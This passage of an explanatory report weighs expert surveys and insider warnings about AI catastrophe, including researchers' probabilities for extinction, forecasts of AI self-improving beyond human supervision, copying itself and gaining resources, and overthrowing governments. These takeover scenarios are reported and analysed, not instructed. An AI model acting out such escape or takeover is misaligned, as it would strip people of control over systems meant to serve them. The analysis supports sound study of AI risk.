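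The Forecasting Research Institute used a variance decomposition to measure how much each kind of disagreement contributes to the spread in experts' forecasts. It found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon such AI will arrive. In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham had argued the reverse, that forecasters largely share the same economic logic and differ over whether AI will ever have transformative capabilities.

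If the institute is right, the arrival of AGI would not settle the argument about growth. An economist who expects 3% growth and one who expects 10% could both keep their views for at least some years afterward.

The finding has a weakness, though, because the rapid scenario has no upper limit. One respondent may imagine AI that is slightly better than people at most tasks, while another imagines a superintelligence. If the second forecasts higher growth, they seem to disagree about economics, but part of the difference comes from imagining different AI. The institute also capped growth at 10% when it pooled the answers, to stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating, so a forecast of 30% counts the same as one of 10%.

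AI researchers seem more willing than economists to believe that technological progress could suddenly accelerate. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. When asked more directly about a dramatic acceleration, the median researcher gave it a 20% chance within two years of high-level machine intelligence and an 80% chance within thirty.

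These answers are hard to reconcile with the economists' 3.5%. Either most economists don't expect AI to speed up technology nearly this much, even when it outperforms people at most tasks, or they think much faster technological progress would add little to growth. The second view is close to Jones's argument about weak links, so it is less strange than it sounds.

### How likely do AI researchers think a catastrophe is?

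AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presented the latest results in September 2026, although the researchers answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and received 2,052 replies. It then removed the people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

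AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. To raise the mean to 18%, the most worried quarter must have given answers averaging more than 33%. Many researchers therefore think catastrophe is very unlikely and many others consider it a serious possibility, so neither the median nor the mean describes both groups.

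The question also sets no deadline, so a researcher who thinks AI will probably be safe for a century but might eventually push humanity aside could reasonably answer 10%. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger makes a much stronger claim. He puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

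In 2023, the median answer to the same question was 5%, so it doubled in about a year. AI researchers have probably become somewhat more worried, but not twice as worried, since the mean rose only from about 16% to 18%. People like round numbers, and very few choose 7% or 8%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. In the latest survey, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, so the median would have been lower if a few dozen of them had said 5% instead.

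Some researchers had already answered the same question in the 2022 survey, and their median was also 5%. The 2016 survey did not include that question, and respondents were asked only how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports a median probability of 5% for a long-run outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", the same as in 2016. Another team asked a similar question in different words and got 2%.

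### How much does the wording matter?

AI Impacts puts differently worded questions to random groups of researchers, so it can measure how much the wording affects the answers. The largest effect is the gap between the dates researchers give for machines that can do every task (HLMI) and machines that can do every occupation. The table shows when researchers thought each would have a 50% chance of being possible.

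| Survey | Researchers | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for the automation of all occupations is shrinking, but it is still most of a lifetime. The way the questions were introduced may explain some of it. Before answering about all occupations, researchers had to consider truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, and name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may make people notice difficulties that they overlook when asked about "every task". Also, only the HLMI question told them to assume that science continues without major disruption.

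We can't tell from this which date is more realistic. But the dates for occupations moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. Nothing that happened in AI in that last year could justify such a large change in a careful forecast, so many researchers presumably had no settled opinion about the dates.

Forecasts also depend on whether researchers are asked for a number of years or a probability. Grace and colleagues asked half of the researchers in how many years HLMI would have a 50% chance of being possible, and the result was 17 years. They asked the other half how likely it was within 10, 20 or 50 years, and those replies implied a 50% chance in 34 years. All the headline dates combine both versions, so the 2047 in the table falls between the first group's 2040 and the second group's 2057.

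The question about catastrophe seems less sensitive to wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, four versions gave similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. The version with the higher median asked only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI, which can't be more likely than AI catastrophes of all kinds. Different people answered each version, so chance may account for part of the difference. But mentioning loss of control gives people a definite story to imagine, which may make the outcome seem more probable. A change in wording can therefore move the median as much as it moved between 2023 and 2024.

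### What counts as a catastrophe?

In surveys, "catastrophe" often means something much smaller than human extinction. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then revise their answers (the Delphi method). They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies add no further safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

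Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable harm to something less tangible, such as democracy. Hurricane Katrina would qualify on cost alone, so these numbers are much less alarming than the same estimates for extinction would be. The risks that stayed above 10% even with reasonable safeguards included environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, which are serious problems but unlikely to cause human extinction.

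Combining the 18 risks as if they were independent would also be a mistake, because many of them overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, falls under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line. Their ranking of the risks is probably more useful than the percentages.

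The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used stricter definitions. AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave about 0.4%. Both groups' estimates were about four or five times as high for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, at 12% for the specialists and 2% for the superforecasters.

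| Survey | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or a similarly severe, permanent loss of power | None | 10% |
| Tournament, AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.4% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% for the most serious risk |

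Most of these figures are compatible. A person could consistently believe that AI has a 20% chance of doing $100 billion of damage by 2030, a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and a 10% chance of eventually taking power from humanity. The conflict is between the specialists and the superforecasters, who answered the same question and gave estimates that differ by a factor of about eight.

In a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. That doesn't necessarily contradict the views above. The researchers could give their own answer, and they had to say what worried them most, not how likely a catastrophe was. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may well worry more about problems that are already here.

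In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of the researchers who answered in 2024 thought that AI's power to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought so about a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. Despite these concerns, the researchers disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

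### Why don't the worried and the sceptical persuade each other?

Misunderstanding can't explain most of the gap between the two sides. In a 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. The worried group, all AI specialists, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. They spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments, but neither group moved much towards the other.

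The institute also asked them to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves and gain resources without help. Participants expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. Both groups seem to have held general views of how the world works that no single piece of news was likely to change.

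They agreed much more about the very long run. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other severe outcomes, such as a collapse in population or in people's well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The sceptics accepted that advanced AI was possible and could be harmful, but mostly thought that things would go wrong more slowly, giving people time to respond, and that the case for disaster this century needed much stronger evidence.

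People who agree that AI could eventually displace humanity disagree about whether it could do so within a lifetime, just as economists who agree on how capable AI will become disagree about how fast an economy can change. In both cases, the more cautious forecasters rely on how slowly large changes have usually happened, and the others think AI will break the pattern. The study was small, and the institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so we can't infer from it how common either view is.

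### Are these the right people to ask?

Only about one in ten of the researchers invited to the latest AI Impacts survey replied. The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, and a commenter in the forum discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* objected that the results could make the field look more worried than it is, because researchers who don't worry about AI may not bother to open a survey about its future.

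About 10% of the people invited to the latest survey replied, and 51% of those respondents gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance. If the people who did not reply were only half as likely to give that answer, the figure for everyone invited would be about 28% (0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 25.5%). That would still be a remarkable share of a scientific field, but not a majority, and the median estimate would be below 10%.

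Grace and colleagues looked for this bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This is reassuring about traits they could check, such as where people work or studied, but they could not directly check the opinions of people who never answered. The problem is worse in the survey on growth. The Forecasting Research Institute contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. The institute's corrections for experience and location made little difference to the results.

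The AI Impacts sample probably also under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because it finds researchers through their publications and these companies now publish less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other experts, and Portfolio notes that the panel's median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Those leaders have seen unreleased systems, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also have products to sell.

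The AI Impacts answers are also old for this field. In December 2024, AI wrote only a small part of the code at companies such as Anthropic. In a newer but much smaller poll, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, gives the results. 30% of the researchers found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system could become a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet almost half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 22% thought that AGI already existed. The sample is too small, and words such as "plausible" are too vague, to compare these results directly with the earlier surveys.

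Understanding how AI works doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting its effects on the world. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack forecasting skill. Superforecasters have shown that skill, but on different questions. Most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a US government tournament about geopolitics. They could soon check whether those forecasts were right, but forecasts about the next eighty years can't be checked so soon, and nobody has a record of making them accurately.

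The little evidence we have suggests that the skill doesn't fully carry over. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups were badly wrong, but the superforecasters were further off, perhaps because relying on past rates of change works poorly when progress speeds up.

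This doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction, which depends on governments, wars and human ingenuity as much as on mathematics. When the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts, it found no clear link between how accurate people were and how worried they were about the distant future. The specialists may have chosen their field because they already thought AI was dangerous. Neither group's claim to expertise is strong enough for us to ignore the other.

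### How can we combine such different estimates?

Suppose three experts put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, 10% and 0.1%. Their mean is (50 + 10 + 0.1) ÷ 3, or about 20%, and their median is 10%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, we convert each probability *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), which gives 1, 0.111 and 0.001. We multiply these to get 0.000111, and take the cube root, which is 0.048. Converting this back into a probability gives 0.048 ÷ 1.048, or about 5%.

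So the same three opinions can produce a headline figure of 20% (the mean), 10% (the median) or 5% (the geometric mean of odds). The methods differ in whose opinion matters most. If the sceptic's estimate fell from 0.1% to 0.001%, the mean would stay at about 20% and the median at 10%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 1%. If instead the most worried expert's estimate rose from 50% to 90%, the mean would rise to 33% and the geometric mean of odds to 9%, while the median would stay at 10%.

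The mean makes sense if we think one of the three is right but have no idea which. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if each has good evidence that the others lack, because very strong evidence against a catastrophe should then count for a lot. It is risky here because hardly anyone has evidence that could distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand, so an expert could drag the result down just by being overconfident. The median is harder to distort, but it ignores how strongly the people on either side of it disagree.

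No formula can make up for opinions that people copied from each other. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. He thinks the models were probably repeating what they learned from their training data, which includes published surveys of experts. It would be a mistake to count them as 241 more experts. Human researchers think for themselves more than the models do, but they also read the same famous arguments and see the same published percentages. The opinions of 1,580 researchers therefore contain much less information than 1,580 independent investigations would.

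## Should claims that sound like science fiction be discounted?

Many people dismiss dramatic forecasts about AGI without looking at any models or surveys, because the claim that machines will soon remake or end civilisation sounds like science fiction. They often reason that most claims like this turn out to be false, and that many of the people making this one work for companies that profit if others believe it. Both are reasonable grounds for some discount, and we can estimate roughly how large it should be.

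### From "too wild" to a probability

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 post about the burden of proof, Karnofsky says that he too first found forecasts of transformative AI too wild to be likely. He then looked for the argument behind that reaction. When a founder says that her start-up will be the next Google, we may find no flaw in her plan, but there are huge numbers of start-ups and almost none become anything like Google. Start-ups are the reference class here, meaning the set of past cases we use to get a starting probability for a new one. The founder has to explain what makes her start-up different.

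We can use Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, to calculate how good her explanation must be:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

If one in 1,000 claims as wild as those about AI comes true, the odds that such a claim is true are 1 to 999 before we consider the evidence for it. To raise its probability to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the evidence must be 111 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (999 ÷ 9 = 111). A positive result on a medical test is about this informative if the test detects 90% of cases of a disease and gives a false alarm for only 0.8% of healthy people. Three independent pieces of evidence would also be enough if each were five times as likely when the claim is true, since 5 × 5 × 5 is 125.

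This is a demanding standard, but people often accept claims that start from much lower odds. If a newspaper prints the winning number of a lottery with ten million tickets, we believe it, because the newspaper would hardly ever print that particular number if another had won. Unlike a lottery draw, which a reporter can watch, a prediction about 2040 can't yet be checked by observation.

### Which past cases should we count?

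The one in 1,000 is invented, and nobody has counted the real rate. We could also compare AI with something other than wild claims.

In Karnofsky's post, the idea that this is the most important century looks least likely when this century is compared with all others. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on which ancestors count as human. If the future lasts as long as the past, there will be up to 100,000 centuries in total, and only one can be the most important.

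We could instead count changes in the long-run growth rate of the economy. The two obvious ones in the past 10,000 years or so are farming and the Industrial Revolution. Or we could count general-purpose technologies. Economists list about two dozen, from the domestication of plants to the internet, and perhaps two of these, farming and steam power, were central to a transition as large as the one transformative AI would bring.

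For each comparison, the table shows how much evidence the claim would need. It also shows how probable the claim would be after seeing the same evidence, which is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

| Comparison | Starting probability | Evidence needed to reach 10% | Probability after evidence of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 11,111 to 1 | 0.02% |
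| Announced revolutions (invented rate) | 1 in 1,000 | 111 to 1 | 2% |
| Changes in the growth rate | 2 in 100 | 5.4 to 1 | 29% |
| General-purpose technologies | 2 in 24 | 1.2 to 1 | 65% |

Two people who agree about the evidence could therefore end up at 2% and 65%. The rows describe slightly different events, which is part of the problem. For example, the last row assumes that AI will mature into a general-purpose technology, while the row above it covers a change from any cause.

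In Overcoming Bias' *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objects to Yudkowsky's fear that a small, obscure AI system could improve itself and take over the world in a weekend. He points out that nearly all innovation has been small, gradual and spread across many industries and places. That is a good reason to doubt a takeover in a weekend, but a weaker reason to doubt a broad acceleration over ten years, which could itself consist of many small innovations.

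A reference class is useful if its members share whatever makes the outcome likely or unlikely. "Claims that sound like science fiction" is a poor one, because what sounds like science fiction depends on what the listener is used to. "All centuries" is also poor, because it treats a century of stone tools as equal to one with computers. Karnofsky corrects for this by supposing a 10% chance that a galaxy-wide civilisation will begin within the next 100 centuries, which gives each of them a chance of about 1 in 1,000. He puts the chance that this century is the most important at 15% to 30%, so he still needs evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by about 180 to 430. He finds some of it in economic history, since the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier ones combined.

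We can also estimate the chance of AGI using only how long people have tried to build it. One way is Laplace's rule, which the French mathematician used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success within the next *m* years is *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). In 2021 the field was 65 years old, so by this rule the chance of AGI by 2036 was 15 ÷ 81, or about 19%.

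That estimate is too high, because the rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research, which would have been unreasonable in 1956. A report that Karnofsky summarises in *Forecasting Transformative AI* starts with a much lower first-year chance and arrives at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. These figures cover only whether AGI will exist, not what it would do, but they show that seventy years of failure is weak evidence against success in the next few decades.

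### Is there a view that isn't strange?

Karnofsky argues in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* that there is no ordinary view of humanity's future, though the demand for extra evidence seems to assume one. He thinks AI could set off a burst of progress this century, after which people or their digital descendants would start to settle the galaxy. A more cautious person might expect this to take 500 years, or even 100,000, but the difference would be invisible on a chart of the universe's almost 14-billion-year history. Both views place us at the very start of the short period in which an almost empty galaxy fills up.

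Someone who thinks this will never happen must believe that something will always prevent it. Perhaps the technology is impossible, or nobody will ever want to use it, or humanity will die out and leave no intelligent machines behind. Karnofsky gives these possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%, but says he would feel very odd calling them overwhelmingly likely.

This is a good reply to anyone who rejects claims about the distant future just because they are large. It has very little bearing on whether AI will transform the world by 2050. A transformation in 30 years and one in 500 may look the same on a chart of the galaxy's history, but they would have quite different consequences for a person alive today.

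In his post on the burden of proof, Karnofsky also distrusts any way of thinking that would lead people who did live in the most important century to conclude that they didn't. But a rule that fails in one century out of 1,000 is still right in the other 999. His objection is stronger as a point about the consequences of error, because that one mistake could matter more than all the correct answers combined.

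### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the Vanderbilt University philosopher Thorstad (2024) applies the discount to a more specific claim. He grants for the sake of argument that AI might reach human level, but denies that self-improving AI would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In a model of Bostrom's that he discusses, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

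Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. The first is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if its starting probability is low, so the principle amounts to Bayes' rule. The second is that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The other three are that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, that physical limits get in the way, and that huge increases in computing power have brought much smaller increases in performance.

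His best historical example is a population forecast. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they put in the article's title. That day has passed, and there are a little over 8 billion people.

Karnofsky relies partly on a similar curve. One of his sources extends the long-run acceleration of the world economy to project explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Its author advises people to read this loosely, and von Foerster's mistake shows why. A curve can fit thousands of years of history and still fail once its cause disappears, as von Foerster's did when birth rates fell. AI might supply a new cause, but we can't learn from the curve whether it will.

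Thorstad's five reasons overlap more than he acknowledges. Long periods of accelerating growth have a low starting probability presumably because ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks appear and resources run out. If we lower the starting probability for these reasons and then also treat them as new evidence, we count them twice. The estimates of *r*, which measures whether AI research would speed itself up, already allow for diminishing returns, and most of their central values are still above 1.

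Thorstad's argument about performance has held up less well. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in chess ratings. But the rating scale is logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. He also wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's measure, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, is at least a candidate, since it has been doubling every few months. But the computing power behind that growth has also increased exponentially, so the trend doesn't show that AI could keep up the pace by itself.

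Thorstad is right that a thousandfold gain in general intelligence within eighteen months deserves a very low probability, and nobody has clearly said what unit would measure such a gain. But he sets aside weaker economic claims, which he says merit serious consideration. AI would not have to be a thousand times as intelligent as people to fit ten years of research into one, or to help somebody seize a country, so we can't apply the same discount to these milder claims.

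### Wells, Simon and the missing list

In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which airmen drop "atomic bombs" on cities. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction a year later. At about the same time Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called the idea of power from atoms "moonshine". In 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs.

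Sceptics often cite early predictions about AI that proved wrong. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

We can learn almost nothing from such examples about how much to discount claims like these. Suppose people have made 1,000 predictions as bold. If 10% came true, there would be 100 successes, and if 0.5% came true, there would be five. Either way, believers could cite a success like Wells's and sceptics could cite a failure like Simon's. To estimate the rate, we would need a full list of bold predictions compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, and no such list exists for predictions this large.

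People who say that AI has always been "just around the corner" also exaggerate the number of failures. According to a historical review that Karnofsky cites in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and few experts afterward spoke of human-level AI as coming soon. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial tasks. So there was one long false alarm about human-level AI, or perhaps two if we count the 1980s, which is little basis for a rate of one in 1,000.

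Some failed predictions were only late. In the late 1950s Simon and his colleague Allen Newell said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took about forty. They were wrong about the date, but anyone who had dismissed a computer champion as fantasy was wrong too. The record of AI is therefore a reason to discount predicted dates more than predictions of what machines will eventually do.

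AI may recently have had another striking success. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) says that nobody had checked the work. However, the Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* says that it had passed several important computer checks, and cites a report that independent mathematicians considered it almost certainly valid. If the proof is valid, something that would have sounded like science fiction in 2021 took five years. It would still be one hand-picked example, from a field where it is unusually easy to tell whether an answer is correct.

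### The warnings of autumn 2026

Alpöge works for the company whose model he praised, and so do many of the people who make the most alarming claims about AI. In autumn 2026, several insiders gave unusually blunt warnings.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its safety methods, publicly agreed that they believe this. In the same reply, he put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

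Hubinger and Coxon both feared a later system that had improved itself faster than people could supervise. Hubinger called the risk from the models of 2026 low. Coxon told CNN that those models could do a lot of damage to infrastructure but were not intelligent enough to cause extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

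In the same week, Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. He co-invented one of the main methods for training chatbots and had recently led safety at the US government's main AI agency. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it enough.

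Christiano gave two conditional estimates in November. In a series of lectures, he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of the other estimate, a one in three chance that within a year AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government if there is no slowdown. This second estimate concerns what AI could do, not what it will do. We can't compare either estimate directly with Hubinger's 10%.

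On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, responded to the news about the Riemann Hypothesis by writing that "superintelligence is arriving" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). Wang expected AI to automate all of AI research, and found it hard to imagine that people could control unlimited self-improvement. He also rejected the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to make it safe.

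Wang thought that intelligence was no longer the obstacle to AI that far outperforms people in every field. The remaining obstacles were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", which he took as a sign that superintelligence is close. Narayanan and Kapoor could conclude from the same list that most of the work is still to be done, because they expect acquiring know-how and running experiments to take decades.

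### Marketing, or a bid to shape the rules?

Critics saw other motives. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, said that some of the messages might be "PR and marketing", since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful, which appeals to investors. An older article in The Wire Science suggests that companies also sacrifice much less by drawing attention to a hypothetical threat than by repairing the harm their products already do.

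Others suspect that the warnings are meant to shape regulation. In 2023 LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would shut out competitors, since a large company can afford safety paperwork that would ruin a small one. LeCun had an interest too, because he worked for Meta, which was then giving its models away and would have suffered from strict rules on open models.

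These motives are plausible, but they don't make the warnings false. By Bayes' rule, a warning is stronger evidence of serious danger the more likely the person was to give it if the danger is serious than if it is small. If a self-interested company would call its product earth-shaking either way, its claim is not evidence for or against the danger, and we should believe what we believed before.

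Wang's post comes closest to a ratio of 1. Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, mostly because of AI, and its investors would be glad to hear that superintelligence was near. Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it. In a later post, Wang praised Meta's safety record.

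But the warning also caused political trouble for Meta. Commentators on the left and the right were horrified, and members of Congress responded by calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. If Wang had only wanted to please investors, he could have left out the part about losing control. Perhaps he was somewhat more likely to write the post if AI is dangerous than if it isn't.

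Coxon gave up his job, so he very probably means what he says, but he could still be wrong. We should expect resignations like his even if the danger is small. Suppose 3,000 people do this kind of research, and each has a one in 1,000 chance each year of becoming so alarmed, for bad reasons, that they resign in public. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

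His colleagues' reaction is more informative. If he were alone in this fear, people who knew the work could have said so. Instead, Hubinger confirmed it and admitted that their employer had no plan for the hardest part of the problem, which companies would not usually publicize shortly before a share sale. Samuel Marks, who also works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. But Anthropic has always attracted people who fear AI, and Hubinger's job is to look for what could go wrong, so we would expect to find many worried people there even if the danger were modest.

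Christiano's statements probably deserve the most weight, because he has changed his mind. Someone who has predicted disaster every year for twenty years would predict it this year whatever had happened, so we learn nothing new from the latest prediction. Christiano used to argue that failure would probably not look like a sudden takeover by a malicious AI system. He expected people to lose influence more slowly, as Overcoming Bias reported at the time. Zvi observes that Christiano's present picture is close to the one he might have drawn in 2016, except for the timing. The change in timing matters a great deal, and Christiano says that recent progress and the continued difficulty of alignment persuaded him. His forecast for the full automation of AI research still ranges from several months to several years, according to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could 'kill'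 most people*.

We can only guess at the ratios. Suppose they are 1.2 for Wang, 1.2 for Coxon, 2 for Hubinger and 3 for Christiano. Their product is about 8.6, which would be the combined ratio if the four statements were independent. But Hubinger was replying to Coxon, and all four had followed the same progress and read about the same incidents, so a combined ratio of 3 seems more realistic. Someone who thought a catastrophe had a 1% chance should then move to about 3%, and someone who began at 10% should move to 25%.

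We also hear mainly from people who are alarmed. Coxon's post received more than 125 million views, according to Mint. A post by an engineer who wasn't worried would get far fewer. Some well-known experts did disagree publicly. Gary Marcus thinks AI could make cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation worse, but sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian news report. The surveys of researchers are a better guide to how common each opinion is, even with their low response rates.

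Company documents are another check, because a company has less freedom in a formal risk assessment than an employee has on social media. In its August 2026 assessment, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as low, but said it was less confident of this than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration". The assessment is much calmer than Coxon's post but points in the same direction.

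### Do plain words help?

Some of the discount that people apply is a reaction to the language rather than to probabilities or motives. Wang called Claude "an alien mind" and wrote about superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans. The second phrase has the same problem as the claims Thorstad attacks, since there is no agreed unit of intelligence. A discount is fair here because evidence cannot do much to support a claim if nobody can say what would make it true or false.

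Amodei explains in *Machines of Loving Grace* why he tries to avoid science-fiction talk. He thinks that people who discuss radical futures too often dwell on uploaded minds and space travel, which makes everything they say seem unreal. He thinks the tone brings in unstated assumptions about what sort of future would be desirable and puts off people who don't share them, though he doesn't claim that such technologies are impossible. For the same reason, he prefers "powerful AI" to "AGI", which he thinks has collected too much hype.

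Amodei also objects to grandiosity. Some leaders of AI companies talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he considers it dangerous to describe practical goals in religious terms or to imagine that companies should shape the world by themselves. He doesn't always follow his own advice, since his phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" sounds like science fiction. But he says how many geniuses there are and how fast they work, so readers can dispute the specifics.

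Critics often use the comparison with fiction as if it were an argument. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how people assess risk in public debate, collects examples. The *Washington Post* called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical" and quoted critics who thought it sounded more like religion than research. *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. Unlike the *Post*'s objection, the editors' point could be correct even if the danger were real. If talk of extinction makes people ignore harm that is already happening, that is a reason to say less about it.

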